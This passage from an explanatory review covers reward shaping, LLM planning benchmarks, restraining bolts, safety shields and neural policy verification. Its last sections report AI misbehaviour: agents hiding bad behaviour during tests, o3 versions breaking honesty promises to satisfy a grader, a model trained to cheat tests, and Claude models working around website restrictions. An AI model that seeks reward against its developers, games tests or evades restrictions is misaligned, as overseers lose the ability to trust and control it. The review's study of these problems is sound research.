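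*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023), supported by TAILOR's grant, avoids this problem by keeping the last term and running two learners on the same experience. The first receives the bonuses and chooses the actions, while the second learns the final policy from the original rewards alone. Given unlimited experience, the second converges to the best policy however bad the simplified model is, as long as the first keeps trying every action occasionally.

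The researchers derive their potentials from a stack of models. In the simplest, each room is one state and actions include going to the next room. Its solution guides learning on a grid of locations, and the grid's solution can guide a robot that moves continuously. Ordinary reinforcement learning did well in a four-room building but didn't converge in a reasonable time in an eight-room one. The guided learner steadily found the best route there, even counting the steps spent learning the room model. Guidance from the grid also helped a simulated robot that had to visit two rooms in order and talk to anyone inside.

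To test the effect of errors in the simplified model, the researchers added a nonexistent passage to the goal, and then a second false passage elsewhere. Each error slowed learning, but the robot still found the best route and did better than without guidance. This is encouraging, but both errors added passages. A map that omitted the only real passage might do more harm, because the bonuses would steer the robot away from it.

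The theory gives a weaker guarantee of how good the guidance is. Cipollone and colleagues bounded the loss from following the shaped policy by 2N(ε + γν)/(1 − γ)², where N is the number of simplified states, ε measures how differently the shaped and the best policy move between rooms, and ν measures how much the value varies among the places where one enters a room. With eight rooms and γ = 0.9, the factor multiplying (ε + γν) is 1,600. No policy can lose more than 1 in these problems, so the bound is informative only if ε and ν are tiny. In practice, the case for the method rests on the experiments, all in simulation.

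### Language models that plan

Large language models, which run most general-purpose agents today, can now plan without any of these methods. Until 2025, studies repeatedly found that they failed at even simple planning problems.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, later updated with newer models) compares language models with planners on 360 problems created for the study, in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest Blocksworld problems had 477 blocks. Each language model received the problem in PDDL, the standard planning language that extends STRIPS, and had one attempt without tools. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. In a second run, the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which makes no difference to a planner. Seipp works at Linköping,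 TAILOR's coordinating university, but the study's funding was Swedish and Brazilian, not from TAILOR.

| System | Type | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Planner, 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Language model | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | Planner, common baseline | 204 | 204 |
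| DeepSeek-R1 | Language model | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 20 | 0 |

Newer models have come out since, so the top score probably understates what language models can do now. Memory of familiar puzzles doesn't explain the result. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning showed that it recognised four of the domains despite the random names, but it lost only seven problems in total across the four it never recognised.

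Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 Spanner problems, while LAMA solved 15 and Scorpion Maidu solved 30. But in Rovers, which involves coordinating several planetary vehicles, Gemini solved only 16 problems to LAMA's 34. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically took seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. This difference in computing requirements may matter more than the number of problems solved for a robot that has to replan every few seconds.

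One way to use less computation is to have a language model write a heuristic once and let a planner use it many times. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp did this with heuristics written in Python. The planner still does the search, so a bad heuristic can waste time but can't produce an invalid plan. *GenePlan* (2026) has language models evolve whole programs that each solve a class of problems, much like the general policies above. The programs averaged 0.91 on a measure of plan quality where 1 is best, against 0.93 for the planner Fast Downward with a 30-minute limit. Removing meaningful names severely reduced the models' ability to write working programs. The language models were GPT-4o and its smaller version, both now old.

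This changes the prospects of TAILOR's work on general policies. Its neural networks needed hours of training for each domain, whereas a language model handles a new domain from its description. The Blocksworld tests of the networks also used at most 20 blocks. But the networks are much smaller than a language model, and once trained they choose each action without a long chain of reasoning, so they may still suit a robot that does the same kind of job all day.

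Researchers still use symbolic methods to check plans. A language model may output an invalid plan, and its failure to find a valid one doesn't show that none exists. Corrêa and colleagues therefore counted a plan only if VAL, an established plan checker, accepted it. The checker in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) similarly reads each action, tests its preconditions against the current state, and tests at the end whether the goal holds. This takes one pass through the plan, however hard the plan was to find. Classical planners are also still clearly better when the plan has to be the shortest possible, since no purely generative method is known to guarantee that.

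Another approach is to have the language model write the formal problem description and a planner solve it. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) compares this with direct planning by language models. Direct planning was competitive in some domains, but its performance dropped sharply in a disguised version of Blocksworld. The models tested included some with only 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest ones. A plan checker that uses the language model's description can't catch mistakes in it. If the description leaves out the rule that a gripper holds one package at a time, the checker will accept a plan that breaks that rule.

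## Keeping a learning agent within rules set by people

A plan checker enforces only the rules that people have written into the problem description. When an agent learns by trial and error, people also need a way to make those rules affect what it does. A designer can meet De Giacomo's demand for human oversight and verification by rewarding the agent for following a rule, blocking actions that would break it, or checking the trained policy before anyone uses it.

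### Rewarding obedience

In *Star Wars*, a droid's owner can attach a "restraining bolt" that limits its behaviour. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, turned the idea into a technique for reinforcement learning. The work predates TAILOR and acknowledges a different EU grant. The bolt belongs to an authority, such as a building's security department, which may care about things the robot can't sense. It works in four steps:

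1. The authority writes a rule in LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces, a language for rules about the order of events in a run that ends. Its operators include "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". The rule that the robot must stop at the security desk before it enters the office is "(not office) until desk". The facts "office" and "desk" come from the authority's sensors.
2. A program translates the rule into a finite automaton. This one has three states: neither place yet, desk first, and office first. Once the robot has reached either place, the automaton's state no longer changes.
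3. After each action, the bolt updates the automaton and sends its state to the robot, which treats it as one more feature of its situation.
4. If the robot satisfies the rule, the bolt adds a bonus to its ordinary reward.

De Giacomo and colleagues proved that the robot can learn an optimal policy for the combined rewards with ordinary methods, using only its own state and the automaton's. Nobody has to model how the authority's sensors relate to the robot's. However, the proof relies on an unstated condition that the authority's other readings don't help to predict what happens next once the robot's state and the automaton's are known. The condition fails, for example, if the authority's camera shows someone about to lock the office and the robot can't see this.

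In one experiment, a simulated robot at a party learned in about a minute to serve each of two guests one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors. The robot could not, on its own, tell the guests apart or remember who had received what. In the arcade game Breakout, two agents with different abilities learned to clear the bricks from left to right with the same restraining bolt. The researchers chose time limits long enough for every experiment to produce a compliant policy, so the results show that agents can learn to comply but don't measure how reliably they do so.

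The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey the rule either. The researchers say it may break the rule during training and even afterwards, because it maximises its total reward and breaking the rule may yield more.

### How large the bonus has to be

Suppose a delivery earns 10 and γ is 0.9, so that every step of delay cuts the value of a reward by a tenth. The forbidden route, which skips the desk, takes 2 steps, and the permitted one takes 8. The forbidden route is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, and the permitted one only 0.9⁸ × 10, or about 4.3. If the bolt pays a bonus B on delivery, the robot obeys only if

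0.9⁸ × (10 + B) > 8.1

so B must exceed about 8.8. With a bonus of 8, a perfectly trained robot breaks the rule every time.

De Giacomo and colleagues wrote that the authority needs to know only the order of magnitude of the agent's rewards, and they left finding the right scale out of the paper. In this example the order of magnitude isn't enough, because the bonus has to exceed 56 if the permitted route takes 20 steps, even though a delivery still earns 10. Their experiments used γ = 0.999, at which delay barely reduces a reward's value, so a bonus of about 0.06 would be enough for the 8-step route.

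A very large bonus would usually solve the problem, but it would also give the robot more reason to trigger the bonus in other ways, such as fooling the desk sensor. If the desk is closed, the robot can't earn a bonus of any size, so the bonus gives it no reason to avoid the short route.

Rules also multiply the number of situations the agent has to learn about. Ten rules with three automaton states each give up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations for every state of the robot. In *Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds*, Lenaers and van Otterlo (2021) tried such combined models on small grids and warned that they don't necessarily scale well.

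### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield checks each action the agent proposes and rejects those that would break the rule, regardless of the agent's incentives. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding (2017)* showed how to compute a shield automatically from a temporal-logic rule and a simplified model of the environment. The shield can protect people both during and after training, and it works however complicated the learner is. Its main drawback is that someone has to supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

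A strict shield also needs yes-or-no answers, whereas a camera usually gives probabilities. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, therefore adjusted the agent's probabilities instead of rejecting actions. If the original policy π takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s), the shielded policy takes it with probability

π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) × π(a | s) / P(safe | s)

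A small logic program computes P(safe | s, a) from the safety rules and the sensor readings. Dividing by P(safe | s), the average safety of the original policy, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In one of their examples, a car's sensor puts the probability of an obstacle ahead at 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If the only alternative is braking, which is always safe, and the original policy accelerates 75% of the time, the policy's average safety is 0.75 × 0.28 + 0.25 = 0.46. The shield lowers the probability of accelerating to 0.21/0.46, or about 46%, which raises average safety to 67%, so the car would still crash in about a third of such situations.

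Yang and colleagues proved that the shielded policy is never less safe than the original, as measured by the logic program. This guarantee is much weaker than a strict shield's, so they added a penalty for unsafe policies during training, which pushes the agent toward safer actions.

The researchers scored violations over 600,000 training steps on a scale from 0 to 1. With imperfect sensors, their method cut the score from 0.90 to 0.01 in a game with stationary fires, but only from 0.82 to 0.59 in a version of Pacman with two moving ghosts. In a car-racing game, a strict shield led to more violations than no shield at all, even with perfect sensors. The researchers attributed this to the car's inertia, which the sensors didn't capture. Because the shield's model left out inertia, its guarantee offered little protection.

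Looking further ahead makes a shield safer. In Pacman, checking two steps instead of one lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.65. But it also takes longer. Evaluating the logic program took 0.01 seconds for one step but 27 seconds for four, which is far too slow for a moving robot.

In November 2026, researchers from the same group at KU Leuven published a way to look ahead with less computation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) applies the shield to whole behaviours, such as driving to the next junction. If each of ten steps is safe with probability 0.98, the whole behaviour is safe with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. The agent can't calculate this in advance without a model of where each step leads, so it learns an estimate from experience.

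On a simulated city map, an agent that learned these estimates during training committed 87% fewer violations than an unshielded agent with the same behaviours, and 83% fewer than an unshielded agent trained under a safety constraint. Agents that had learned the estimates beforehand committed almost none. However, the researchers assumed that the rules were correct and the sensors perfect, and supplied the four behaviours themselves.

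### Checking the finished policy

Designers can also leave training unchanged and try to prove that the resulting policy is safe. Testing can't prove this, because the policy may fail in an untested state. In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) present their method for verifying neural network policies. They worked at Saarland University with German funding, not TAILOR's.

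The method sorts states into groups by simple conditions, such as whether a truck carries at least three packages. For each pair of groups, a solver determines whether the policy could take an action that leads from a state in one group to a state in the other. If no chain of such steps connects a permitted starting state to an unsafe one, the policy is safe. Grouping states can add routes that don't exist, but it keeps every real one, so a proof of safety for the groups also holds for the individual states.

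The false routes cause false alarms, and at first the researchers had to choose good conditions by hand. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) automated this choice in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, which TUPLES, a later EU project, partly funded. When their program finds a route to an unsafe state, it checks whether the policy would take it. If not, the program adds conditions that separate the states it had wrongly grouped together, and tries again.

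They ran the program on 27 policies with a limit of 12 hours each. It proved 14 safe, found a route to an unsafe state for six, and ran out of time on seven. An established general-purpose model checker didn't prove any of them safe. All three policies for a delivery truck were unsafe because, from some permitted starting state, they took an overloaded truck onto a bridge, even though their training had penalised this.

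The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons each. For one puzzle with four blocks, the proof took six minutes with 16 neurons per layer and seven hours with 64. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies (2026)*, the computation needed for solver-based verification grows exponentially with network size in the worst case. The Saarland researchers also left graph neural networks for future work. TAILOR's planning research used this kind of network to learn general policies.

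*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies (2023)* points out that the method requires access to the network's internals and a formal model of the problem. The model can include actions that fail, such as a gripper that slips, but the method ignores how likely each failure is. It therefore counts a policy as unsafe whether the policy reaches an unsafe state once in a million runs or in half of them.

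### When no strategy is sure to succeed

In 2021, Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin proposed best-effort synthesis for goals that no strategy is sure to reach. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds in all the same cases and at least one more, and a best-effort strategy is one that no other strategy dominates. Suppose two doors lead to the office and either may be locked. Trying the second door when the first is locked dominates giving up, so giving up is not best-effort. The researchers showed that a best-effort strategy always exists and that finding one is no harder in the worst case than ordinary synthesis.

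The definition ignores probabilities. If the robot has time for only one door, the definition lets it choose either, even if the left one is open 99% of the time and the right one 10%. A robot following decision theory would choose the left one.

Best-effort synthesis can also favour reckless behaviour. Suppose the goal is to deliver the package without ever entering the server room. Standing still never achieves this, so a strategy that succeeds in some cases and takes the robot into the server room in others dominates it. A designer who prefers no delivery to a broken rule has to impose the rule separately, for example with a shield.

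### Noticing failures and asking for help

Since the world may differ from the model, the robot also has to monitor what happens. An action model makes basic monitoring easy. After a pick-up, the model predicts that the robot holds the package, and if the gripper's sensor detects no package, the robot can try again or make a new plan. *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, a 2025 textbook by Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, describes agents that have several methods for a task and switch to another when one fails.

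The automaton for an LTLf rule can also serve as a monitor. But in the desk example, it detects the violation only after the robot has entered the office, so it can limit the damage but can't prevent the mistake.

Deciding when to ask a person is harder. For AI systems that configure themselves, TAILOR proposed a supervising program that warns the user to call an expert when it can no longer guarantee safe use. For agents that act, the roadmap lacked a standard for recognising questionable decisions, and a probabilistic shield could provide part of it. The agent might ask for help whenever its estimated safety falls below 95%, as it did in the car example, where it was 67%. This would catch dangers that the written rules cover, but not decisions that are objectionable for reasons nobody thought to write down.

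TUPLES, a project that part-funded the Saarland work, continued this line of research for planning and scheduling. Its *Building tools for trustworthy AI systems* describes the partners' aim to guarantee the safety of some plans and policies in advance and to verify or test others afterwards. Their five case studies are aircraft manufacturing, flight assistance, football recruitment, waste collection and energy planning. The partner companies develop decision-support systems, which are easier to oversee because a person can reject a bad plan before anyone acts on it.

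### Agents that can recognise a test

Even a perfect proof covers only the rule as written. The party robot is not allowed to serve alcohol to minors, but leaving a glass on a table beside a child might not count as serving. De Giacomo and colleagues suggested that the bolt could use a commercial face-recognition service, but the rule would then protect only the children the service recognises as children.

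An office robot would exploit such gaps by accident, but a more capable agent might do so deliberately. In *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argued that testing can't establish the safety of a sufficiently capable long-term planner trained by reinforcement learning. Such an agent tries to maximise its reward over a long period, and because people can withhold that reward, it has a reason to stop them from interfering. Testing for this is dangerous if the agent gets a real opportunity to interfere with people's control, and reveals little if it doesn't, because an agent that recognises the test can behave well and wait. They concluded that governments should not let developers build such agents.

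One reply is that an agent trained with rewards needn't pursue reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) accept that a model can earn high rewards without representing reward at all. But a model that aims to satisfy its grader (the automatic process that scores its outputs) behaves just like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards the right things.

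To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same language model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the grader's influence grew during training. This influence also grew in gpt-oss-120b after training that taught the model to cheat on tests for a higher score.

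This is evidence for one premise of Cohen and colleagues' argument, that reinforcement learning can produce a system that pursues reward against its developers' wishes. It isn't evidence that the system would plan for years or resist control, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. The experiment also suggests that testing is less hopeless than Cohen and colleagues feared. The researchers changed the model's beliefs through training instead of in the prompt, which makes the test harder for the model to recognise, although a good result still wouldn't be proof.

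The concern now extends beyond artificial experiments. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around restrictions.

A formal proof would answer the objection about testing, because a solver examines the network itself and the agent can't mislead it by behaving well only during tests. But the largest networks in the Saarland experiments had only a few thousand weights, whereas gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion. A proof would also need a formal model of the agent's environment, and nobody has one for the open internet.

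Restraining bolts seem the least suitable for a reward-seeking agent, because they give it another reward to seek. If fooling the desk sensor is easier than stopping at the desk, the bonus encourages the agent to fool the sensor.

Shields are more promising, because they don't depend on the size of the agent. A program could check every action of a language-model agent and block, for instance, all payments and all messages to outside addresses. But someone has to list the forbidden actions, and the program has to recognise them in any form. An agent that works around restrictions may also find a harmful action that isn't on the list.
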